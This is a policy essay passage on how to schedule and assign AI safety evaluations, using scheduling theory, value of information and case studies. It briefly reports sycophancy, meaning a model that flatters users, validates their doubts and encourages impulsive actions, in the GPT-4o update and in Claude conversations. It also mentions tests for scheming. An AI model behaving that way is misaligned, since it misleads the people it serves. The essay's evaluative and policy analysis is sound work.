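Working on several tests at once wouldn't help. If the team split its time equally between A and B, it would finish A in month 4 and B in month 7. If it built A first, it would finish A in month 2, before its deadline, and still finish B in month 7. One exception is a project with long waits, such as a human trial that needs ethics approval, because the team can do other work while it waits.

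### Earliest deadline first

The simplest rule is to build the test with the earliest deadline first. Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, credit it to J. R. Jackson (1955). The rule minimises the maximum lateness, which is how late the most delayed test is.

The rule works because swapping two neighbouring jobs that are in the wrong order, with the later deadline first, never increases the maximum lateness. The pair still finishes at the same time, so no other job moves. The job with the earlier deadline finishes sooner. The other job now finishes when its neighbour used to, but it is less late than its neighbour was because its deadline is later. Repeated swaps turn any order into the one the rule gives.

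It follows that if any order can meet every deadline, this one does, so a planner should try it first. If every evaluation is on time, severity doesn't matter, because the planner doesn't have to choose which ones to delay.

In the example, the rule gives the order A, D, B, C. The team finishes A and D on time, B three months late and C nine months late. No order can make the longest delay shorter than nine months. But the rule does badly if a late test is worthless. The tests finished on time then have a total weight of only 7, less than if the team had started with the most severe risk, because the rule doesn't account for weight or development time. The four months spent on D make B late, although B has twice the weight of D.

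A planner who ranked evaluations only by how soon the harm might come would make much the same mistake.

### The most evaluations on time

When some tests have to be late, the planner could minimize the number of late ones. J. Michael Moore solved this problem in *An n Job, One Machine Sequencing Algorithm* (1968). Menezes and Plaxton (2026), in *Moore's Greedy Algorithm for Minimizing the Number of Late Jobs*, explain that the article contains two methods. Moore's own method considers the shortest jobs first and keeps each one that still fits. The simpler Moore-Hodgson method, which Moore attributed to T. J. Hodgson, appeared in a brief supplement without a separate proof. Others later supplied one.

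The Moore-Hodgson method adds jobs to the plan in order of deadline. Whenever the newest job would finish late, it drops the longest job in the plan, which may be the new one. Dropping any job means one fewer job finishes on time, but dropping the longest leaves the most time for later jobs. At every step, the plan contains as many on-time jobs as possible, in the least total time.

In the example, the method accepts A and then D. Adding B would take the plan to month 11, past B's deadline, so the method drops B, the longest of the three. Adding C would take the plan to month 18, so the method drops C as well. The team delivers A and D, and no plan delivers more than two tests on time. But the combined weight of A and D is again only 7, because the method counts tests and ignores weights.

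Lenstra and Shmoys' book illustrates this problem with a story. Two of its authors were once circling a foggy airport among so many planes that some seemed likely to run out of fuel before they could land. Finding the landing order with the fewest crashes is easy, but finding the one with the fewest deaths is hard, because planes carry different numbers of people. The two were in a very small plane, so they were reassured to think the controllers might settle for the easier problem, which counts every plane equally.

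An evaluation planner who counts finished tests will favour small ones in the same way. Lenstra and Shmoys show that the Moore-Hodgson method also maximises the total weight of jobs finished on time if longer jobs never have more weight than shorter ones. The example doesn't meet that condition, because the longest test, C, is also the most valuable.

Without this condition, no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly, because the problem includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. But four tests give only 16 possible sets to check, and a computer can handle dozens of tests if the weights are modest whole numbers.

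The best plan is to build A and then C, for a combined weight of 13. The team finishes A in month 2 and C in month 14, which is C's deadline. C has the latest deadline of the four but must start by month 2, so the latest start date from the previous section is a better guide to urgency than the deadline. The start date can't determine the order alone, because D must also start by month 2, and the team needs the weights to choose C over D.

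### When every month of delay has a cost

So far, we have assumed that a test is worthless if it misses its deadline. Suppose instead that harm builds up each month until a test is ready, and that the test's weight is the harm per month. The total harm is then the sum of each test's weight multiplied by the number of months until the team finishes it.

*Various optimizers for single‐stage production* (Smith, 1956) gives the solution, which is to divide each job's weight by the time it takes and do the jobs in order from highest ratio to lowest. For the four tests, the ratios are 1.6 for B, 1.5 for A, 1.0 for D and 0.83 for C, so the order is B, A, D, C.

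Swapping neighbours explains this rule too. Building B before A delays A by five months at a loss of 3 a month, or 15 in total. Building A before B delays B by two months at a loss of 8 a month, or 16 in total, so B should go first. The same comparison works for any neighbouring pair, so if an order breaks the rule, swapping two neighbours will improve it.

| Order | Weight delivered on time | Total cost if harm builds up monthly |
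|---|---|---|
| Most severe first: C, B, D, A | 10 | 409 |
| Earliest deadline first: A, D, B, C | 7 | 348 |
| Smith's rule: B, A, D, C | 8 | 335 |
| Most weight on time: A, C, B, D | 13 | 390 |
| A, B, D, C | 11 | 336 |

The right order depends on how delay reduces the value of a test. If a test loses all its value when it misses a deadline, C should come second. If a test loses some value with each month of delay, C should come last, because putting it first would delay the other three tests by a year. Starting with the most severe risk is a poor choice in both cases.

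The four tests would probably not all follow the same pattern. If people are already getting harmful advice about self-harm, every month without a test allows more harm. A test of election persuasion loses most of its value on polling day.

A planner who is unsure of the pattern might prefer the last order in the table, which delivers a weight of 11 by the deadlines and has a monthly cost only 1 above the minimum. Four tests have only 24 possible orders, so the planner can also give each test its own cost pattern and compare every order.

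Moore's article also covers penalties for delay that rise differently for each job, but the aim there is to keep the largest single penalty as low as possible. Lenstra and Shmoys describe a later, simpler method in which the planner fills the last place first, choosing the job that would have the smallest penalty if it finished then, and repeats this for the remaining jobs. This approach suits an institution that mainly fears one disastrous delay and can tolerate several smaller ones.

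### Adding a second team

A second team of equal skill would raise the weight delivered on time from 13 to 21. One team would build A and C while the other built B. D would still be late, because neither team would have time for it.

If B took four months instead of five, two teams could finish all four evaluations on time, with the second team finishing D in month 4 and B in month 8. A single team would gain nothing from that change, since A and C would still be its best plan. If B took only two months, a single team would also benefit, because it could build B and then C for a total weight of 18. Saving a month helps only if it lets a team meet another deadline or reduces a continuing harm.

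### What a result is worth

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. By this definition, a test that can't change any decision has zero value even when the risk is severe, so severity alone doesn't justify giving a test a large weight.

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do £20 million of damage, and delaying the release to fix any danger would cost £3 million. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected cost of £4 million, so the company should delay and pay £3 million. With a perfect test, it would delay only if the model was dangerous, at an expected cost of £0.6 million. The test is worth the difference, £2.4 million, before subtracting the cost of building it.

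If the test never gives a false alarm but misses half of dangerous models, its value falls to £0.7 million. If it misses four out of five, the chance of danger after a pass is still about 17% and the expected damage £3.3 million. The company should then delay whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. A perfect test would also be worth nothing if a regulator had already ordered the delay.

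This can change the order of the four evaluations. Suppose the company has decided to install strong biological safeguards whatever the novice trial finds, and no other decision depends on the trial. The weight of C then falls from 10 to zero, although the biological risk is just as severe. The team should then build A and B.

Planners therefore need to know who will use a result, and how, before they assign a weight. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends asking whether the decision-maker will rely on the evaluation alone or experts will analyse the results first. A test that is one of several sources will often add less than one that determines the decision by itself.

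A test's value also depends on whether anyone can act on its findings. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) studied a firm whose evaluation programme produced findings every fortnight, but which changed its live system only three times in five months. This suggests that the firm found problems faster than it could fix them, although it could also have been bundling many repairs into a few releases. If repairs were the bottleneck, another engineer to make them would probably have helped more than another test.

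More tests can make decisions harder. *From More to Better* (2026) notes that each additional evaluation makes the overall results harder to interpret, and recommends giving every evaluation a clear role. For example, a poor result on a test of rare but damaging failures might be enough to block a launch, while a poor result on a single debugging task might only help developers fix a weakness.

Some candidate evaluations can be dropped before the rest are ranked. Mougan and colleagues consider an evaluation unnecessary if another is at least as effective and less burdensome overall, counting both development and running. They add that comparing tests still requires research, because a test can be informative in some respects and weak in others.

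Sometimes several tests inform the same decision, and one bad result is enough to settle it. Lenstra and Shmoys give a rule for ordering such tests, originally for inspecting the parts of a machine. The rule divides the time each test takes by its chance of finding a fault, and the test with the lowest figure goes first. Suppose a question set takes one month and has a 20% chance of stopping a release, while a human trial takes twelve months and has a 60% chance. The figures are 5 and 20, so the question set goes first. The expected time is 10.6 months in this order and 12.4 in the other. The rule assumes that the results are independent, which is unlikely for two tests of the same biological ability, so the real saving would be different.

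### Uncertain weights and development times

People will disagree about the weights, but some disagreements don't affect what the team should do next. The only pairs of tests the team can deliver on time are A with B, A with C, and A with D. If late tests are worthless and A has any value, every best plan starts with A.

After finishing A, the team should choose whichever of B, C and D has the greatest weight. If experts lowered the weight of C from 10 to 7, B would become the better choice. But this dispute is less urgent than it would look from the scores alone, because the team will be busy with A for two months and the experts can debate C's weight in the meantime.

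Smith's rule is less sensitive to the weight of C, which would have to rise from 10 to more than 12 to move C ahead of even D. The order of A and B would reverse if B took about ten days longer than planned, but this hardly matters because the two orders give almost the same total weighted delay.

Building A and then C delivers the most weight on time if both tests finish on schedule, but development times are uncertain. This plan has no slack, so a one-month overrun on either test would make C late, and the team would deliver only A on time, for a weight of 3. Building A and then B would still deliver a weight of 11 on time after a one-month overrun.

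If A and B are certain to be on time, C is the better second choice only if it has more than an 80% chance of meeting its deadline, since 80% of 10 is 8. A twelve-month human trial with no slack is unlikely to be that reliable, so the plan worth 13 if everything finishes on time is probably worse than the plan worth 11.

*Scheduling to Minimize the Number of Late Jobs* handles uncertain durations by accepting a job only if its chance of being on time is above a set level, and then uses a modified form of Moore's method. This prevents plans that work only if nothing goes wrong. But a fixed level can exclude a job worth the risk. If C had a weight of 20 and a 60% chance of being on time, its expected value would be 12, more than the certain 8 from B.

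The other two rules work better when development times are uncertain. Lenstra and Shmoys' book shows that Smith's rule still minimises the expected weighted sum of completion times if planners use average development times. Earliest deadline first doesn't use development times, so it still minimises the expected maximum lateness as long as the deadlines are known.

Planners can also revise the order as they learn more. In an example by Michael Pinedo in the same book, three jobs each take 2 or 8 units of time and are each due at time 1 or time 5, with equal probability in both cases. A fixed order completes an average of 0.375 jobs on time. Choosing the next job after each one finishes raises this to 0.4375, and being able to abandon a job midway raises it to 0.6875.

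The example assumes that a team loses nothing by stopping a test, which is not true of a trial that has already recruited participants. The team would lose less by stopping at the end of a pilot, so it could decide then whether to continue or move on to another test.

### Evaluations that share components

The rules so far treat each test as a separate project, but two tests may need some of the same software, such as code that runs a model and records what it does. Suppose B and D share a month of this work, so whichever is built second takes a month less. With two teams, one could build D and then B, finishing them in months 4 and 8, while the other built A and C, and all four would be on time. If different teams built B and D, one team would have to wait for the other to finish the shared software or write its own.

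One team doing D and then B would deliver a weight of 12, compared with 11 for A and B. A and C would deliver 13 if both finished on time, but D and B would be the better choice if C was likely to be late. D and B would also have no slack, so the team would need to be confident of finishing both on time.

A shared component can also be a separate job, but planners should rank it together with the tests that need it. Alone, it has no weight because it provides no information about a risk, so Smith's rule would put it last. Suppose a component takes three months and is needed for a test that takes one more month and has a weight of 5. Together they take four months, for a weight-to-time ratio of 1.25. An unrelated test that takes three months and has a weight of 4 has a ratio of 1.33, so it should go first.

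If the component allows a second one-month test with a weight of 5, the group has a weight of 10 and takes five months. Its ratio is now 2, so the team should build the component first. A funder who judged each project by its own results might never pay for the component.

Planners using the earliest-deadline-first rule can set a deadline for any component that a test needs. If a test is due in month 8 and takes two months once the component is ready, the component is due in month 6. If several tests need the component, it takes the earliest date that any of them requires. Lenstra and Shmoys show that the rule then puts every component before the tests that depend on it and still minimises the maximum lateness.

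## Which developer is quickest and when speed should decide

How long an evaluation takes depends partly on who builds it. The urgency rule favours the quickest developer, which has to mean the one who will have an effective evaluation soonest. A developer who publishes a test in month 2 and then spends four months repairing its scoring is slower than one who publishes a sound test in month 5.

Even a sound test has little use until the people who rely on it have good reason to trust it. A fair comparison of developers' speed therefore includes the time to get permission, staff and a contract, the time to build and validate the test, and the time others need to check it.

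### Capable first, then suitable

Thurnherr and colleagues choose a developer in two steps. They first ask who could do the work at all. Candidates need expertise in the risk and in the testing method, clearance for any classified material, enough access to the model, and enough money. Anyone who lacks one of these is ruled out, however fast they are.

The next step is to compare the remaining candidates by speed and independence. The more important it is to prevent the harm, the more independence matters. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, Thurnherr and colleagues also ask whether a public body could tell if the finished test didn't work, and how long that would take.

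Candidates that fall short at the first step may still be usable, because they can acquire some of what they lack. A government institute could negotiate model access for an outside evaluator or temporarily take on its legal liability. If that takes three weeks and the evaluator would finish two months before anyone else, dropping it at the start would be a mistake. Other gaps are harder to close. Private developers, for example, can't work with the most sensitive national security material.

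Thurnherr and colleagues apply the procedure to the risk that a model could help someone develop a biological weapon by supplying public information. They suggest a human uplift study, which needs no classified information and little technical skill. Ordinary access to the model is enough unless the company plans to release the model openly. They assume the study would be fairly cheap because it involves no long technical process. The only demanding requirement is then knowledge of the subject, so decision-makers can choose among many candidate developers according to how urgent the test is and how much they want to prevent the harm.

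The $1.9 million novice trial described earlier suggests that the assumption about cost was wrong. If a developer also needs people who can manage such a trial, few developers could do it. A virology department might have the knowledge but nobody to organise 153 participants. Active Site, which has already run such a trial, would probably be quicker than an AI company with far more money.

The memo's appendix recommends that public bodies fund several outside groups for this evaluation and possibly require AI companies to build tests that others can verify. If the test were urgent, it would be sensible to start by funding a group that has done similar work and having an institute arrange its access to new models.

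### What speeds and slows each developer

| Developer | Main advantages for speed | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Has the unreleased model, engineers and records of real use | Other priorities, and little reason to look for bad news |
| AI security institute | Can get early access to models and use classified information | Hiring, procurement and caution with public money |
| Independent evaluator | Has tools and staff from earlier tests | Short access to models and the search for funding |
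| Academics | Have subject experts and can choose their own questions | Ethics approval and slow publication |
| Grant-funded group | Can start with a small project and no public tender | Waiting for the grant, and few staff |

Records of real use can save a company months. An Anthropic study, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026, used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. An outside group would first have to persuade users to share their conversations.

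Institutes can negotiate for access that other outsiders lack. According to a roadmap on the OECD's policy site, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Several kinds of developer have tested chatbots on elections, which allows a rough comparison of their speed. In January 2024 a group of election officials and researchers at Columbia University tested five models and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. The results came out the next month, a week before the Super Tuesday primaries, as AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* reported. The group had more than 40 members and used only 26 questions, according to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*.

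Larger studies took longer. Academics who collected 16 million AI responses around the 2024 US presidential election were still publishing their first conclusions in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, on the July 2024 British election, appeared in 2025. It examined whether using AI changed what people knew about political issues, which is harder to find out than whether a chatbot gives the right polling place. Both studies came too late to help voters in the elections they covered.

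Public bodies can also be quick. The Dutch data protection authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often, and it warned voters not to rely on chatbots for advice in the October 2025 parliamentary election (Erikson, 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*). The type of organisation therefore seems a poor guide to speed. The size of the question and whether the developer already has the people and tools probably matter more.

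### The European tender

The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, decided to buy many of its evaluations from outside. In the spring of 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported an upcoming tender worth €9.08 million. The formal call, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), put the value at €9.33 million.

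| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the call |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 25 August 2025 | Bids are due |
| January 2026 | Work begins on the contract for sociotechnical risks |
| 2 February 2026 | The winner of the contract for weapons risks announces its selection |

*EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) lists the six parts of the tender. Five cover weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks such as damage to democratic processes. The sixth is for software to test AI agents.

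Technopolis Group, a consultancy, leads the sociotechnical work, which runs until the end of 2028. The weapons contract went to a consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).

The weapons announcement came almost seven months after the call. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would have become about 2.7 times as long between the call and the announcement. A tender can therefore take up most of the available time before anyone starts writing test questions.

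The consortium can recover some of this time by reusing tests. One member, SecureBio (2026), will contribute its existing Virology Capabilities Test and build new tests where there are gaps. The budget is also a limit, because each part of the tender averages about €1.6 million, roughly what the novice trial cost, and each contract has to pay for several years of work.

The UK's technology department, DSIT, moved faster when it needed an organisation to employ the experts behind the International AI Safety Report. It published a notice of the planned contract, *International Resource* (2025), on 23 April 2025. It awarded the £720,000 contract on 19 May and could sign it from 2 June, 40 days after the notice. However, this contract was much smaller and was not for an evaluation. The report had also been through two editions already, so the department knew what it needed.

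The European contracts may be the better example for evaluations. The seven months were slow for the first test, but having contracts in place may save time on later ones. The Commission's notice includes complex evaluations on demand, such as uplift studies, so the AI Office can ask an existing contractor to start when the next urgent risk appears, as long as the risk falls within a contract and the money has not run out.

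Contracts don't remove the need for staff who can judge the work. The EU AI Office (2026) was still recruiting technology specialists in July. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter quotes Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser, warning that national enforcers lack money and talent and lose experts to companies that pay more.

### Accountability and efficiency in nine other industries

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, by Stein and colleagues, helps explain why governments accept some of this delay. In the nine auditing regimes studied, public authorities, or private auditors they appointed, tended to be more involved where there were high risks and sensitive information. But too much public involvement can make a regime less efficient.

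Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical testing, especially when evaluators need to see some or all of a model's inner workings. A private market under public oversight may be more efficient for tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs, and for audits of a company's governance and security. Even with this division of work, they estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees for evaluations, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

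Thurnherr and colleagues reasonably extend this trade-off from running tests to building them. But a private group can build a test and hand it to a public body to run, which can keep some of the private sector's speed without losing accountability. This doesn't work if designing the test requires secret information or close access to one particular model.

### A sycophantic model without a test for sycophancy

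OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

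OpenAI explained in a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that it had discussed the risk for some time but had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but nobody had turned that work into a release test. OpenAI could probably have built the test faster than any other developer, but it didn't build it in time, because being able to build a test quickly doesn't give a company a reason to start.

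Some expert testers reported before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is a rough measure or a tester's judgment.

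This shows how a commercial measure can outweigh a safety concern without anyone intending it, not that OpenAI designed its tests to get a good result. User approval was part of both the training and the release decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the company gave more weight to immediate satisfaction than to possible harm. It also notes that ten days before the update, OpenAI had removed mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before release. Mass manipulation is a different risk from flattery, but both cases show how much a company's choice of what to test matters.

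Outsiders could have developed a general test for sycophancy on older models, but only OpenAI could have run it on the update before release or let someone else do so. For risks like this one, the quickest safe arrangement may be for an outside group to build the test in advance and the company to agree to run it on every update, including small ones.

### Seven chatbots and an election

The US midterm elections had a fixed date, 3 November 2026. During October, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested how seven chatbots answered voters' questions, on behalf of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported the results on 2 November.

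Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. When asked about voting in a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

A report published the day before an election can still warn people to check their polling place, but it can't help anyone who has already missed a registration deadline. Voters needed to know about chatbots' registration errors weeks earlier, and the companies needed the results even sooner, so they could correct their chatbots. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

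Others had moved sooner. The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from autumn 2025 and the following winter. On 20 May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported that Forum AI had found at least one factual error in almost 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. These studies had more time to influence the companies, but chatbots can change quickly. The center's *AI and Elections* reports that Google replaced written summaries with lists of links during the study. An early test of election answers therefore needs a short repeat close to the election.

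Anthropic objected that the October test had partly used an interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Innovating for the Public Good replied that an internal comparison with the web version had given similar results. The same dispute arose in 2024, when Meta dismissed the Columbia group's findings as "meaningless" because the group had not tested the product the public used. Outside testers use developer interfaces because they can send many questions quickly. Publishing a small comparison with the public version would take little work and make their results much harder to dismiss.

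The October testers also had a commercial interest. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Dewey Square's Tim Chambers says candidates increasingly ask how to improve what AI says about them, and his firm advises on this. The firm may benefit from publicity about chatbots' influence on voters, but that gives it no obvious reason to mark Claude down more than ChatGPT. The best protection against this kind of interest is that anyone with the same questions can repeat the test.

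### When testing needs legal permission

Some developers can't start, however quick they would be. Under British law, developers risked prosecution if they tested whether an AI system could create images of child sexual abuse, according to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025). Testers who found a flaw would have been the most exposed, because they could have created an illegal image when the safeguard failed.

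In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate AI developers and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). The foundation is one of the few organisations allowed to search for child abuse images online, and the reports of AI-generated abuse images it recorded had more than doubled in a year.

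The bill became law on 29 April 2026, more than five months after the announcement, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Under the Act, the Secretary of State can permit relevant organisations, but not just anyone, to possess image generators for purposes such as testing, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. In this case, engineering speed mattered only after the government had acted.

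The harm was already happening, so the urgency rule applied. But a planner who asked only who could build a test fastest would have missed the main cause of delay, which was the need for a legal change. That change should have had its own latest start date, calculated backwards from the day testers needed to begin. Permission to test shouldn't be too easy to get, though, since someone posing as a tester could use it as cover for a crime. Limiting permission to a short list of designated organisations with secure facilities seems worth some lost speed.

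### When the quickest developer has an interest in the result

The main objection to letting speed decide is that the quickest developer will often be the company whose model is under test. The company may want to release the model on schedule, and it can influence the result without falsifying anything by choosing easy questions, setting a high threshold for danger or stopping elicitation early. Thurnherr and colleagues think the seriousness of this conflict of interest depends partly on how severe the risk is and on whether outsiders can verify the test.

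Other developers have conflicts of interest too. An independent evaluator that relies on AI companies for repeat business has a reason to keep them happy. A campaign group may get more attention for an alarming result than for a dull one.

One answer is to have outsiders verify the company's test. A public body could run the test on several models whose abilities it already knows and check whether the scores rank them correctly. It could also have independent experts re-mark a sample of the answers. This fails when the checkers can't get the access or data they need, or can't finish before the decision. It can also miss whatever the test leaves out. If outsiders had repeated OpenAI's tests in April 2025, they would presumably have got the same reassuring results, because none of those tests measured sycophancy.

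An institute and a company could also build the test jointly, with the institute choosing the threat and the threshold while the company supplies engineers and model access. This would avoid a long check at the end, because the institute would have seen the test being built. Joint work fails if the two sides spend months negotiating. It also fails if the institute has too few experts to challenge the company's choices, because the institute's name would make a weak test look independent. Where access is voluntary, the company can also threaten to withdraw it.

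The company could also build a quick first version while an independent developer works on a successor. *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report by the campaign group Liberties, shows the value of a quick version. It was published on 7 April, during Hungary's election campaign, and found that ChatGPT and Gemini did not give reliable political guidance. A final report after the vote could have been more thorough, but it would have come too late to help those voters.

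Suppose a harm costs £1 million a month. A company's test, ready in month 3, would lead to measures that prevent 60% of it, and an independent test, ready in month 7, would raise that to 90%. Using the company's test in the meantime prevents an extra £2.4 million of harm. But if having it makes funders less eager to pay for the independent test, each month that test is delayed costs £300,000. An eight-month delay would cancel the £2.4 million gain, even before counting the cost of building the company's test.

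The funder should therefore commit money to the successor before the first version comes out and set a date after which nobody may rely on the first version. These steps are not enough if the first decision is irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights.

### When speed should decide

Planners can compare each candidate's total time with the date of the decision. The months in this example are invented:

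| Developer | Permission, staff and contract | Building | Outside checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| AI security institute | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Independent evaluator, new tender | 7 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| Independent evaluator, existing contract | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The company builds its test fastest, but the evaluator with an existing contract has a trustworthy test first. If the decision is nine months away, three of the four candidates can be ready in time. Finishing earlier then helps little unless harm is building up, so the planner should choose mainly by quality and independence. If the decision is six months away, only the evaluator with a contract can be ready in time, and speed and independence favour the same candidate.

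The difficult case is a decision due in four months, when only the company's unchecked test will be ready. Decision-makers should still want that test. If it finds a danger, they have good reason to believe the result, because the company would have preferred not to find one. If it finds nothing, they should decide almost as if they had no test, and postpone any step they can't reverse until someone has checked the test. If a test comes from a group that gains from alarming results, they should instead be cautious about a finding of danger.

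Speed should therefore decide when only a faster developer can deliver a useful result in time, or when each month without a test allows more harm. Planners must also consider what else the quickest developer could be doing. If one evaluator is the fastest choice for three urgent tests, it can't start them all at once, and a slower developer who is free today may finish the third sooner. As the earlier example with two teams showed, a second developer can meet deadlines that the first would miss.

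## Objections to putting urgency first, and other ways to choose

The urgency rule can only set priorities if some risks fail its conditions. A large expert survey from late 2025 suggests that almost every risk meets the condition that a reasonable worst case includes near-term harm. A stricter rule could still favour quick tests over important ones, or tests over safeguards. Several other ways of choosing what to test don't depend on urgency.

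### When almost every risk qualifies

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

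For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once for a world with no new measures against AI risks and once for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective ones. These were the five risks they rated most severe:

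| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5), no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With them, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5%.

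The survey's lowest figures are about a thousand times higher than the UK's 2016 cut-off of 1 in 20,000 over five years, so all 24 risks would pass. The experts may well be too pessimistic, since they were not trained forecasters and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than most. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe gave chances of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. But all 24 risks would still pass if the true figures were a hundred times lower than the survey's.

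The survey doesn't provide a good alternative ranking. The five highest severity scores differ by only 0.05 points. The scale also treats $100 billion in losses as equal to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, so an expensive harm that kills nobody can count as catastrophic. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts for their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

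More importantly, the survey did not ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk, or whether a test would help. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to build AI, which no test of a model can measure. Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% (environmental harm, inequality and power centralisation) depend largely on markets and policy. Other categories are too broad for a single test. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for instance, covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with a chatbot.

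The objection is therefore right about the first condition, but the other steps in the selection process can narrow the list. A planner can drop risks that testing an AI system wouldn't help anyone manage, and then those that already have an adequate test. The planner can then order many of the remaining risks by the latest date that work on each test must start.

### Slower and graver risks

A team that always builds the most urgent test next may never start on a test for a more serious but more distant risk. Thurnherr and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in their footnote on evaluations that take years to build.

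The footnote favors tests that are slow to build, which are not always the ones for the gravest risks. If a catastrophe could come in eight years and its test takes six months to build, the footnote doesn't apply, and nothing else in the rule would make the test urgent for years. Waiting would be sensible if the date were reliable, but experts have been wrong by years about when dangerous abilities would arrive.

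The footnote also doesn't specify who gives up staff for the slow test. Suppose a team of eight receives requests for four urgent tests a year, each needing 24 person-months. These take up all 96 of the team's person-months, so the team never starts a less urgent test that also needs 24 person-months but addresses a graver risk. If the team reserves two people for that test, they can finish it in a year, but the other six can build only three of the urgent ones.

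The reserve is worth having if the test for the graver risk is worth more than the least valuable urgent test. To compare them, the team has to judge severity, which the urgency rule leaves out. A fixed reserve lets the team make this judgement once a year instead of every time an urgent request arrives.

### False assurance from a hurried test

A test built in a hurry may miss a danger and leave people more confident than they were before. Companies often use test results in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), these arguments often rely on the assumption that a model probably can't cause harm with an ability it doesn't show in tests. *Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, argues that developers should state and justify such assumptions.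 A rushed team will find this assumption harder to justify because it has less time to draw out the model's abilities.

Rushed tests can also raise false alarms. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its operators, rely on anecdotes and lack hypotheses and control conditions. Without a control condition, testers can't tell whether a model was scheming or acted for an innocent reason.

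Trusting a weak test can be worse than having none. In the earlier release example, a test that missed four out of five dangerous models was worth nothing, because the company should have delayed whatever the result. If the company trusts the test and releases any model that passes, it has a 16% chance of causing £20 million of damage, which is an expected cost of £3.2 million. Delays add £0.12 million on average, bringing the total to £3.32 million, compared with £3 million for delaying without a test.

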